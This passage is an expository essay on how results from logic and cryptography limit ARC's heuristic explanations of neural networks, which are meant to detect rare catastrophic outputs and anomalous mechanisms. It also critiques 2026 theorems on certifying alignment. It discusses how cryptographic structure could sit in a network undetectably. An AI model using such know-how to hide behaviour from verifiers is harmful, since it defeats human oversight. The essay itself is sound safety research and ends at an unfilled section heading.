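# Limits on heuristic explanations of neural networks from cryptography and logic

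## What a heuristic explanation is and how it can fail

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called parameters. A training process adjusts these numbers until the program does well on a set of examples. Developers can read every parameter and still have no idea why the network gives the answers it does. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical argument, weaker than a proof, for why a network behaves a particular way, and is meant to be read by another program. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what their operators want, has developed the idea since 2022. ARC hopes to find such explanations automatically and use them to catch dangerous behaviour that testing misses. Results in logic and cryptography, the oldest from the 1930s, limit how far this can work.

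### Why testing and proof fall short

Developers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it. They pick the parameters that do best on the training examples, then test the network on examples they held back. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) points out that this procedure is bad at estimating rare failures and at predicting behavior on unfamiliar kinds of input, and that it does not show when a network has reached the right answer for an unexpected reason.

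Rare failures are the easiest of these to quantify. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a second program inspects a network's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If the three are independent, the program flags about one input in 10<sup>18</sup>, so a tester drawing inputs at random needs roughly that many to see a flag. Someone who knows the three conditions and that they are independent can estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples in total. ARC says real networks will have much messier structure than this, but the appeal of the approach is needing far fewer samples.

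Proof is the traditional way to cover every input at once. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too demanding for large networks. The evidence comes from Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to pick the largest of several numbers. They then wrote a range of proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof that checks every input gives the tightest bound but is very long. Shorter proofs give weaker bounds, down to the trivial one that accuracy is at least 0%.

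ARC thinks good proofs are hard to find because a proof has to account for every interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must assume the worst about it. Applying this to all large networks means extrapolating from one tiny transformer, and nobody has proved that good proofs about large networks are impossible. Still, the difficulty is familiar in mathematics, where it tends to be very hard to prove that something *lacks* structure. For instance, the digits of π look random and a gas spreads evenly across a room, but it is hard to prove either fact in a precise model.

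### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Mathematicians often reach a good guess long before they have a proof. Christiano and colleagues' main example is the twin prime conjecture, unproved when they wrote, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but if the two events are independent, it is the product, 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>. This predicts about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> twin prime pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit as N increases.

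The multiplication step relies on the presumption of independence, the default of treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument links them. For average values it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Everything else in the twin prime argument is ordinary deduction. A heuristic argument is reasoning of this sort. It yields a best guess about a mathematical quantity and, unlike a proof, stays open to revision. Christiano and colleagues credit an essentially identical statement of the principle to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. More recently, ARC has used "heuristic" for any numerical approximation that may lack a rigorous justification, such as treating an unknown distribution as a bell curve, though assuming independence remains the standard case.

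Such a guess can be badly wrong. The only primes of the form x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the reasoning used for x and x + 2 again predicts N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. For twin primes, the known corrections are smaller. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After all such adjustments, the estimate rises by about 30%. A heuristic argument can give probability 1 to something false because its probability accounts only for luck, and not for the chance that somebody will notice a connection.

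### Estimators, verifiers and explanations

Logicians formalize proof checking with a proof verifier, an efficient program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns "true", "false" or "?", where "?" means the candidate neither proves nor disproves the statement. Christiano and colleagues wanted an equivalent for heuristic arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a *set* of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity.

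An estimator always returns a number, which is a default guess when the set of arguments is empty. It takes a set because no single heuristic argument is conclusive. A valid proof from Alice would make Bob's opinion irrelevant, but if she offers a heuristic argument, the estimator has to combine it with whatever Bob has found on the other side. Researchers in this area usually write an argument as π and often call it advice, because it is meant to point out structure that the estimator would otherwise miss.

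A small logic circuit shows the machinery at work. Each input bit is a fair coin flip, and the simplest possible estimator goes through the gates in order, giving each one a probability of outputting 1 as if its inputs were unrelated. Christiano and colleagues run this on a circuit with three inputs whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. The estimator assigns each earlier gate a probability of 3/8, and so it computes

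$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64},$$

a little under a half. The true probability is a quarter. The two earlier gates share an input and therefore tend to agree, which the presumption of independence ignores. Advice that names the correlation would let a better estimator correct the figure.

A heuristic explanation is a heuristic argument for why a network shows a given behaviour, so an accurate estimate of how often the behaviour occurs is not enough. Suppose somebody runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. That is excellent evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that it is even better evidence than a heuristic argument, because it leaves no hidden consideration to overlook. But it does not show what in the circuit produces the result. They therefore look for estimators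 that reason forward from the circuit's definition rather than generalise from observed outputs, though they admit they cannot formally define this difference. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calls such methods "mechanistic" because they work from the mechanisms inside the network, but the word still has no formal definition.

Interpretability research also studies what goes on inside networks, but usually so that people can understand it. A heuristic explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people. ARC expects it to be written in some formal language, and possibly to be as large and unreadable as the network itself. Such an explanation is suited to checking by machine, like a formal proof, but is uncertain, like interpretability research.

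ARC has two main uses in mind for heuristic explanations. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model gives a rare kind of output, even one that never appeared in testing. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that comes from a different internal mechanism than usual.

### A worked example: SHA-256

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, a program that scrambles a message into 256 random-looking bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? There are 2<sup>256</sup> inputs, about 10<sup>77</sup>, which is too many to check. Christiano and colleagues get an estimate by using the presumption of independence three times.

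They begin inside the circuit. If the input bits are fair coin flips, and the inputs to every operation are independent of one another, then essentially every intermediate value comes out uniformly random. In particular, each output bit is 0 half the time. Next they treat the 256 output bits as independent of one another, which gives any one input a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> of producing all zeros. Finally they treat the outputs for different inputs as independent. The probability that every input misses is then 1 − 2<sup>−256</sup> multiplied by itself 2<sup>256</sup> times, and the probability of at least one hit is

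$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

The 1/e appears because (1 − 1/n)<sup>n</sup> approaches 1/e as n grows. If n lottery tickets each win independently with probability 1/n, the expected number of winners is 1, and the chance of no winner is about 37% when n is large.

SHA-256 is a fixed function, so either some input gives all zeros or none does. The 63% is a best guess given the structure pointed out so far, and several things could change it.

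The most direct evidence would be an input that works, which would raise the estimate to 1. Each input that fails lowers the estimate by only on the order of 2<sup>−256</sup>, so a trillion failures would not change its first fifty decimal places.

New structure could change the estimate far more. If someone showed that two particular output bits always agree, each input's chance would double, the expected number of hits would be 2, and the estimate would rise to about 86%. If the two bits always differed, an output of all zeros would be impossible. If someone proved that no two 256-bit inputs share an output, every one of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs would have to occur, including all zeros, and the estimate would be 1. These discoveries are hypothetical and would be very surprising. According to Christiano and colleagues, even an argument that moved the estimate by 2<sup>−128</sup>,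 around three parts in 10<sup>39</sup>, would count as a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break such functions. The estimate is stable because people have looked hard for structure and not found it, though nobody has proved that there is none.

Large revisions do happen elsewhere. Fermat's last theorem includes the claim that a<sup>3</sup> + b<sup>3</sup> = c<sup>3</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers. The obvious heuristic argument predicts with probability 1 that a solution exists, but it expects only about three with a and b up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. Under the heuristic, that outcome had a probability of about 5%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. An algebraic identity overturns the estimate. It turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this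 way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument centuries before anyone proved the full theorem, but it was far from obvious.

### Terms from complexity theory and cryptography

An estimator is only as good as the arguments it receives, so it matters how hard those arguments are to find. In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Trying every input to a circuit is not efficient, because each extra input bit doubles the number of inputs to try.

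NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. One such problem is whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. Finding such an input may take impractically long, but anyone who has one can prove the answer is "yes" by running the circuit once. The SHA-256 question has this form, and its certificate is only 256 bits long.

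coNP is the mirror image, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked certificates. Does a circuit output 1 on *every* input? A single counterexample refutes the claim. Confirming it seems to require much more, and the standard conjecture is that some true claims of this form have no short certificate in any proof system. Unfortunately, safety claims tend to look like this. "This network never produces a catastrophic output" is easy to refute with one bad input and may have no short confirmation.

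Exhaustive search eventually solves NP and coNP problems, but some classes of questions are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers all of them correctly, however long it runs. In 1936, Alan Turing gave the example of whether a given computer program ever stops. If the program stops, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting establishes in general that it never will. Programs that can run without limit raise this problem, but a network with a fixed number of input bits does not by itself, since one could in principle list all its outputs.

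Cryptography makes practical use of problems that are hard to solve. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. Designers of hash functions such as SHA-256 aim for this property. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200, the generator can produce at most 2<sup>100</sup> of the 2<sup>200</sup> possible strings, fewer than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Anyone with the seed can quickly show that a string is one of these rare outputs, but no efficient test can detect this without the seed. Cryptographers have proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

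### Three kinds of limit

In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* split the plan into three tasks: define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC thought finding explanations was the task most likely to fail. The limits from logic and cryptography fall into slightly different groups, according to what goes wrong.

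A network's behavior may have no explanation. This possibility requires a limit on length, because a table of all 2<sup>n</sup> outputs of a circuit with n input bits is technically an argument for anything the circuit does. Christiano and colleagues accept such a table as an explanation but consider it a bad one. If a circuit unexpectedly outputs 1 on every input, the table replaces one surprise with 2<sup>n</sup> smaller ones. In ARC's 2025 formulation, an explanation is short if its length is at most proportional to the number of parameters in the network. A network that does something extraordinary with no short explanation would then show that such explanations don't always exist. ARC is betting that this does not happen, based on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle.

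A short explanation may also exist that no efficient search can find. A pseudorandom string is the basic example, because its seed explains it completely but the generator is designed to keep anyone from recovering the seed. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting code, might hide the workings of whole programs in a similar way. ARC acknowledges that an explanation out of reach is of little practical use. But a limit on search depends on what the searcher starts with, since someone who watched the string being generated could have written down the seed.

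The remaining possibility is that the available explanations are misleading. For example, an advocate might want a high estimate for a sum of a thousand terms, each +1 or −1. The advocate works out only the terms that equal +1 and submits those. Each calculation is correct, but each can make the estimate less accurate. Proofs do not have this weakness, because a valid proof is equally good whoever chose it. But a search that favours heuristic arguments for a network's safety will make the network look safer than it is.

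An estimator returns a number even where a proof verifier would return a question mark, so its output doesn't show which of these failures has happened, or whether any has. An estimated one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure could rest on a thorough account of the network, or it could be the default guess for a network whose dangerous structure nobody pointed out. The failures also have different remedies. Faster computers and better search can't help if no short explanation exists, but if one does, a record of how the network was produced might help a great deal in finding it.

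ARC's own confidence varies in the same way. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) described the plan as resting mainly on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds.

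## Limits from logic: incompleteness and undecidability

ARC's bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations resembles a hope that the mathematician David Hilbert held in the early twentieth century. He wanted a single system of axioms that would settle every mathematical question and that mathematicians could prove free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such system exists. Their theorems concern proofs and exact answers, while a heuristic argument only has to support a best guess, so it isn't obvious how far the theorems apply to heuristic arguments.

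### What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

Turing's theorem of 1936, that no program can determine for every program whether it eventually stops, is the easiest to derive. Suppose such a program H existed. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's output. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. D can run H on its own code because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

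Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published five years earlier, follows from the same idea. Take any consistent system of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough to trace a computation step by step. Suppose it proved every true statement of the form "this program never stops". Then one could find out whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. Such a proof could not be wrong, because if the program did stop, the system could also prove that by tracing it to its end, and would be inconsistent. One of the two methods would therefore eventually give the right answer, which contradicts Turing's theorem. So some program never stops, and the system can't prove that it never stops. Gödel also gave a specific example of a truth that such a system can't prove, namely its own consistency.

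In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether programs stop to program behaviour in general. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and some lack it. No program can decide such a property correctly in every case. "Never produces a harmful output" is one such property. Given any program M, one can write a second program that runs M and, if M stops, produces something harmful. The second program is harmless exactly when M runs forever, so a perfect test for harmlessness would solve Turing's problem of deciding whether a program stops.

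This limit remains even if a checker is given advice, such as a certificate that a program is harmless. Suppose every harmless program had a certificate, however long, that another program could check. Then an algorithm could decide whether any program is harmless by searching for a certificate while running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, until it found either a certificate or harmful behavior. No algorithm can decide this for all programs that can run without limit, so some harmless programs of this kind have no certificate of any length.

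Some statements have proofs, but only extremely long ones. Gödel showed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. For example, take a standard system T and the statement "this statement has no proof in T shorter than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols". If T had a proof that short, the statement would be false, and T could refute it by exhibiting the proof, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, the statement is true. T can prove it by checking all the shorter strings one by one, but any proof in T must have at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. A system that also assumes T's consistency can prove the statement using the reasoning in this paragraph, which takes a few pages when written out in full.

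This speed-up theorem is a problem for anyone who wants short explanations, because the length of an explanation depends on what one may assume. It may be less of a problem for heuristic arguments than for proofs, because an estimator that assigned a very high probability to T being consistent could accept the short argument with slightly less than full confidence.

### A statement about its own estimate

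The diagonal construction also works on heuristic estimators. Write $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, S)$ for the probability that an estimator gives a statement φ when it has the set of arguments S. Fix a finite set S, and let φ be the statement that this very estimate is below a half:

$$\varphi \iff \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, S) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

φ is true if the estimator assigns it a probability below 1/2 and false otherwise, so every possible estimate is on the wrong side. For example, φ is true if the estimate is 0.3 and false if it is 0.8.

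The mistake is easy to correct because an estimator is an efficient program, so anyone can run it on φ and S and record each step. The record is fairly short, and it settles φ by proving what the estimate was. Once the record is added to S as a new argument, the estimator can return exactly 1 or 0 without contradiction, because φ is only about the estimate from the old set. A new statement about the enlarged set then makes the estimator wrong again, until someone records another run. Each of these statements has a short explanation that is not yet in the set of arguments given to the estimator.

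A statement about the limit of all estimates is harder to deal with. Suppose that the estimate for any statement settles down as more and more arguments come in, and write $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_\infty$ for the value it approaches. Now take

$$G \iff \tilde{\mathbb{E}}_\infty(G) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

As before, the limit is below a half if G is true and at least a half if G is false. But this time no further argument can correct it, because the limit already reflects every argument. Running the estimator can't settle G either, since the limit depends on infinitely many runs.

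An estimator can avoid this only if its estimates never settle. Christiano and colleagues think that is acceptable. One of their examples is, roughly, the statement that any argument in its own favour can be answered by others that bring its estimate back down towards zero. They expect the statement to be true and its estimate to swing back and forth forever, because each argument that raises the estimate also becomes evidence against the statement.

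Christiano and colleagues use a statement similar to G to show that no estimator can become permanently certain of every truth. They want only a much weaker property, which they call soundness. An estimator is sound if arguments never push its estimate for a true statement towards zero in a way that later arguments can't reverse. They know of no diagonal argument against soundness, but they point out that an estimator can achieve it trivially, by keeping a little probability on every statement it cannot disprove.

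### How logical induction handles the paradox

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier theory of mathematical guesswork and proves results about statements like these. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover settles statements one at a time. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. The paper proves that a computable algorithm can produce such prices.

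In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues considered a sequence of statements, one for each day, of the form "this statement's price today is below p". They proved that the prices converge to p. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the statements if prices stayed well below p, which would make them true, or by selling them if prices stayed well above p, which would make them false. A trader can't exploit tiny differences, because the definition requires orders to change continuously with the price, which rules out switching abruptly from buying to selling at exactly p.

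The researchers compare this to a friend who can read your beliefs with a scanner and asks how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80% at 10am tomorrow. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show. Once the day is over, the theorem prover can compute the probability that was assigned and settle the statement, just as a recorded run settles φ.

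A logical inductor must be wrong about the version of G that refers to its own limiting prices. It can't avoid this by letting its price for G oscillate forever, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every fixed statement converges. However, if the axioms are true, they can neither prove nor refute G. Another of the theorems keeps the limiting price of any such statement strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor can't be completely wrong.

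Undecidability is also compatible with good guesses about which programs stop. Suppose an efficient program lists an endless sequence of programs, all of which stop. On day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability that the nth program stops. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if the program takes far longer than n days to finish. If none of the listed programs stops, the inductor's probability that the nth one stops within any given computable time limit approaches 0. No such guarantee is possible for arbitrary programs taken one at a time.

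Logical induction falls short of explaining anything. A logical inductor learns from track records, and Christiano and colleagues note that the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not make it more confident in the conjecture until it had seen similar arguments succeed. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. But it does show that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

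### Truths without a reason

Gödel's unprovable statements are about proof itself, but Conway (2013) argued in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* that simple arithmetic probably contains many more unprovable statements. His main example is a rule that multiplies an even whole number by 3/2, and multiplies an odd one by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 4, this gives 6, 9, 7, 5 and then 4 again. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, and apparently never returns to 8. The rule can also run backwards, because every number has exactly one predecessor.

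If about half the large numbers in the sequence are even, each step multiplies them by about 1.06 on average, and running the rule backwards makes them grow at nearly the same rate. Conway followed the numbers from 8 beyond 10<sup>400</sup> in both directions. For them to form a closed loop, a huge number reached going forwards would have to equal one reached going backwards. Conway called it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that this never happens. But he saw nothing in the rule that forbids a loop, so he saw no reason to expect a proof.

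This is an opinion, and Conway expected that it couldn't be proved either, but he did prove a theorem about a related kind of game. A player starts with a whole number and repeatedly multiplies it by the first fraction in a fixed list that makes the product a whole number. Conway showed that games like this can simulate any computer program. There is one list of 24 fractions such that, for any consistent axioms of the usual kind, some starting number never reaches 1 but the axioms can't prove that it never does.

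Conway admitted that one of his findings casts some doubt on the heuristic argument about 8. The numbers starting from 82 shrink by a factor of about 76,000 over one stretch of 227 steps, although at the average rate they would grow by a factor of around 500,000.

Christiano and colleagues agree that unprovable truths are probably common. They imagine a complicated function f that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no bias or other structure, and consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values equal 1. If the values behave like coin flips, the probability that the claim is false is less than one in 10<sup>28</sup>. Yet a proof would have to use some structure in f, and f has none.

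In both examples the truth has no proof, but a heuristic argument predicts it. Other truths lack even a heuristic argument. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program stops if coin flips determine its code. Its binary digits are as unpredictable as coin flips, because no computable procedure can guess the first k of them with a probability much better than 2<sup>−k</sup>. If the thousandth digit is 1, nobody can give a reason for it, but it isn't surprising, since the chance was a half.

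A statement that gives the first 100 binary digits correctly has a probability of around 2<sup>−100</sup>, but its truth is not a surprising coincidence, because it takes about 100 bits to write down and one of the 2<sup>100</sup> statements of this form has to be true. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of counting to decide how unlikely a truth can be before it needs an explanation. There are at most 2<sup>k</sup> statements of k bits. If a well-calibrated estimator assigned each of them a probability a thousand times smaller than 2<sup>−k</sup>, the expected number of true ones would be at most 1/1,000. With a suitable encoding, the same bound covers statements of all lengths together.

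A truth is an outrageous coincidence only if its estimate is far below 2<sup>−k</sup>, where k is its length in bits. ARC expects that some further argument will always raise such an estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar lower bound for logical inductors, with k replaced by the length of the shortest program that prints the statement. However, that bound holds because a logical inductor never rules out anything the axioms leave open, so it provides no evidence that there is a reason for the truth.

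### Where undecidability stops

Trying every input settles any question about the outputs of a fixed network whose inputs have limited length. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257. It has 50,257<sup>1,024</sup> possible full-length inputs, or about 10<sup>4814</sup>. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody will ever carry out this check, although it is logically possible.

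Undecidability requires something to be unbounded. This could be the running time or memory, as with a model that runs in a loop and can store as many notes as it needs, or the number of systems. For example, a program could generate an endless series of larger and larger networks. The nth network could simulate the first n steps of an arbitrary program and misbehave if that program has halted. Deciding whether all the networks are safe is then as hard as the halting problem.

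For one fixed network, the same difficulty becomes one of length, because a coNP claim such as "no input makes this network misbehave" may have no short certificate. Christiano and colleagues point out that soundness is trivial here, because an exhaustive check is always available. They suggest a stricter condition that also counts length. For every true statement and every set of arguments against it, there should be a reply whose length, plus any remaining surprise, is not much more than the combined length of the statement and the opposing arguments. Surprise is the number of bits by which the estimate still falls short of certainty. A statement about a network includes the network's parameters, so the condition allows an explanation about as long as the network, but not a table of 10<sup>4814</sup> outputs. Christiano and colleagues consider some version of this condition plausible, but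 they don't have a final one.

The diagonal argument also becomes weaker. A network could defeat an estimator by running it on the network's own parameters and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. But the estimator's whole computation would have to fit inside the network, which is impossible if the estimator uses more steps than the network. A system that runs in a loop without a time limit could still defeat the estimator this way.

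### Two impossibility theorems from 2026

These distinctions matter for *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), which argues that no procedure for declaring AI systems aligned or misaligned can be sound, complete, and tractable at once. An aligned system is defined as one that behaves correctly on all possible inputs. A procedure is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is at most a fixed power of the system's size.

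Under the first theorem, no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this is Rice's theorem applied to alignment. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed context length and finite numerical precision fall outside this case. For ordinary feedforward networks, the theorem relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that a standard verification problem is NP-complete, and on the usual assumption that such problems have no efficient solution.

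This fits the distinction between undecidable problems and those that are decidable but computationally hard, though Agarwal's wording is too broad. The theorem is supposed to cover every property that some networks have and others lack, but one such property is "outputs 1 when all inputs are 0", which can be checked with a single run. NP-completeness is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The limits of a procedure that receives only the network also tell us little about the limits of one that receives a good explanation as well.

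Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and some aligned system and some misaligned system will give the same outputs on all of them. The procedure must give both systems the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. This argument is valid if the procedure sees only outputs. The proof relies on this assumption without stating it, but Agarwal defines the procedure as receiving the system itself.

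In the paper's own illustration, each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when its input is greater than θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of tests can separate all the aligned systems from the misaligned ones, but anyone who can read θ can do so by comparing it with 0.05. That procedure is sound, complete and tractable. Heuristic explanations are meant to use a network's internals in this way, so the second theorem doesn't limit them.

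Agarwal also reports an attempt to certify that the output of a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The verifier tracked the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. It certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area but was inconclusive at 64%. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory, but the verifier reads the weights and covers every input at once, so untested inputs did not cause the failure. It failed because it ignores how the units are related, which makes its ranges too wide. ARC describes the same difficulty with proofs. An exact check would be easy here. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value in the square must occur at a corner of one of them.

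### Gödel sentences and irreducible computation

In 2025, ARC published a formal conjecture that surprising behaviour has an explanation. A critic objected that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments doesn't avoid Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because any precise system of heuristic arguments has some limit to its power and therefore has its own Gödel sentence. From within the system, the truth of that sentence would look like a coincidence. The speed-up theorem suggests that other truths would have explanations, but absurdly long ones.

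The critic also appealed to what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, the idea that many simple processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they do is to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, never stops, there may be no further explanation of why. On this view, most mathematical truths are like this, and mathematicians overlook them because they prefer to study structured things.

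ARC replied that such truths are not surprising enough to need a reason. If each of the 1,024 possibilities that 10 bits can specify has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten of them should occur by chance, and none of those ten needs an explanation. A coincidence that takes n bits to specify needs a reason only if its probability is far below 2<sup>−n</sup>. The digits of Ω don't meet this threshold, so they don't need a reason either.

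The reply works well against the argument from irreducibility. An arbitrary automaton that keeps running is no more remarkable than a coin that lands heads, so ARC can accept that there is no explanation for why it keeps running. The reply also handles diagonal statements such as φ, because an estimator that gives them a probability near one half never assigns a low probability to the truth.

The consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is a harder case. ZFC allows infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. So its consistency looks like an outrageous coincidence, and Gödel showed that ZFC can't prove that it is consistent. Christiano and colleagues call statements like this the best candidate counterexample they know of to their view that striking regularities have explanations.

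Christiano and colleagues sketch two possible explanations. One starts from the idea behind the axioms, in which mathematicians build sets in stages from simpler ones. If the process goes on long enough, it produces a collection in which all the axioms hold, which would make ZFC consistent. But ZFC can't prove that the process gets that far, and they have no idea whether a heuristic estimator should find it plausible.

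The other explanation relies on an estimator that treats the existence of a good argument for a claim as a reason to believe it. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. The estimator could then conclude that all the axioms together are consistent. A proof system can't reason this way, because by a 1955 theorem of Martin Löb, it can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Christiano and colleagues see no sign that Löb's theorem applies to estimators, but they say nobody can judge either explanation without a working estimator to test it on.

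The consistency problem is less severe for a fixed network. Suppose a circuit reads a string of n symbols and outputs 1 if the string is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the circuit never outputs 1 on any of the enormous number of possible strings. Any such proof can use only axioms of at most n symbols, and ZFC can prove that those axioms are consistent. The length of that consistency proof grows only as a fixed power of n, so there is a reasonably short explanation of why the circuit never outputs 1. The method doesn't extend to a circuit that checks proofs in a much stronger system than the one available for the explanation.

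## Limits from cryptography: structure that exists but cannot be found

Gödel's and Turing's theorems leave open the possibility that every striking behaviour of a fixed network has a fairly short explanation. Cryptography gives reason to doubt that anyone could always find it. Cryptographers can build programs whose explanation is only 128 bits long, yet there seems to be no practical way to recover those bits from the finished program alone. This remains uncertain because nobody has proved the assumptions behind these constructions, and in 2026 AI systems found attacks on some closely related ones.

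### A 128-bit explanation

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits. One candidate encrypts the numbers 0 and 1 with AES, a widely used cipher, using the seed as the secret key, and joins the two 128-bit results. For any 256-bit string y, let C<sub>y</sub> be the circuit that takes a seed s, computes G(s), and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

If each bit of G(s) behaves like a fair coin, it matches the corresponding bit of y half the time. The presumption of independence then gives a default estimate of 2<sup>−256</sup> for the probability that all 256 bits match and C<sub>y</sub> outputs 1 on a random seed. Averaged over every possible y, this estimate is exactly right, because each seed produces exactly one of the 2<sup>256</sup> strings.

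The default estimate of 2<sup>−256</sup> is wrong for every y. There are 2<sup>128</sup> seeds, so the true probability is either 0 or a positive multiple of 2<sup>−128</sup>. If y came from 256 coin flips, the probability is almost certainly 0, since at most one string in 2<sup>128</sup> has a seed. If somebody made y by running G on a seed, the probability is at least 2<sup>−128</sup>, so the default is too low by a factor of at least 2<sup>128</sup>.

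Suppose an efficient estimator, without any advice, gave high estimates for strings made from seeds and low estimates for strings made from coin flips. Anyone could then test a string y by building C<sub>y</sub>, running the estimator, and checking whether the estimate is above, say, 2<sup>−192</sup>. This would efficiently distinguish G's output from random bits. So if G is a secure pseudorandom generator, the estimator has to treat the two kinds of string almost alike. If half the strings come from seeds, it can output 2<sup>−129</sup> every time, which is right on average but doesn't show which strings have a seed.

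Given s as advice, the estimator computes G(s), finds that it equals y, and raises its estimate to 2<sup>−128</sup>. It still treats the other seeds as independent and unlikely to produce y, so together they add only about 2<sup>−256</sup>. The advice is half as long as y and far shorter than a description of the circuit, which for AES has tens of thousands of gates. But finding s by trial and error is infeasible. A billion machines that each tried a billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

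Under the counting rule for outrageous coincidences, C<sub>y</sub> doesn't need an explanation. The default probability that some seed produces y is 2<sup>−128</sup>, but y takes 256 bits to write down, so we should expect some strings of this length to have seeds. C<sub>y</sub> has an explanation anyway, so the example is consistent with ARC's bet that good explanations exist, but it is a clear case of an explanation that an efficient search can't find.

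Cryptography can't hide roughly how often a circuit outputs 1, because anyone can run the circuit on random inputs, and 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the frequency to within about a percentage point. Any fact about the circuit's output that efficient methods can't detect must therefore concern either something very rare or the reason for a behaviour. Unfortunately, ARC wants heuristic explanations to learn about rare failures and the reasons for behaviour.

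### What obfuscation can hide

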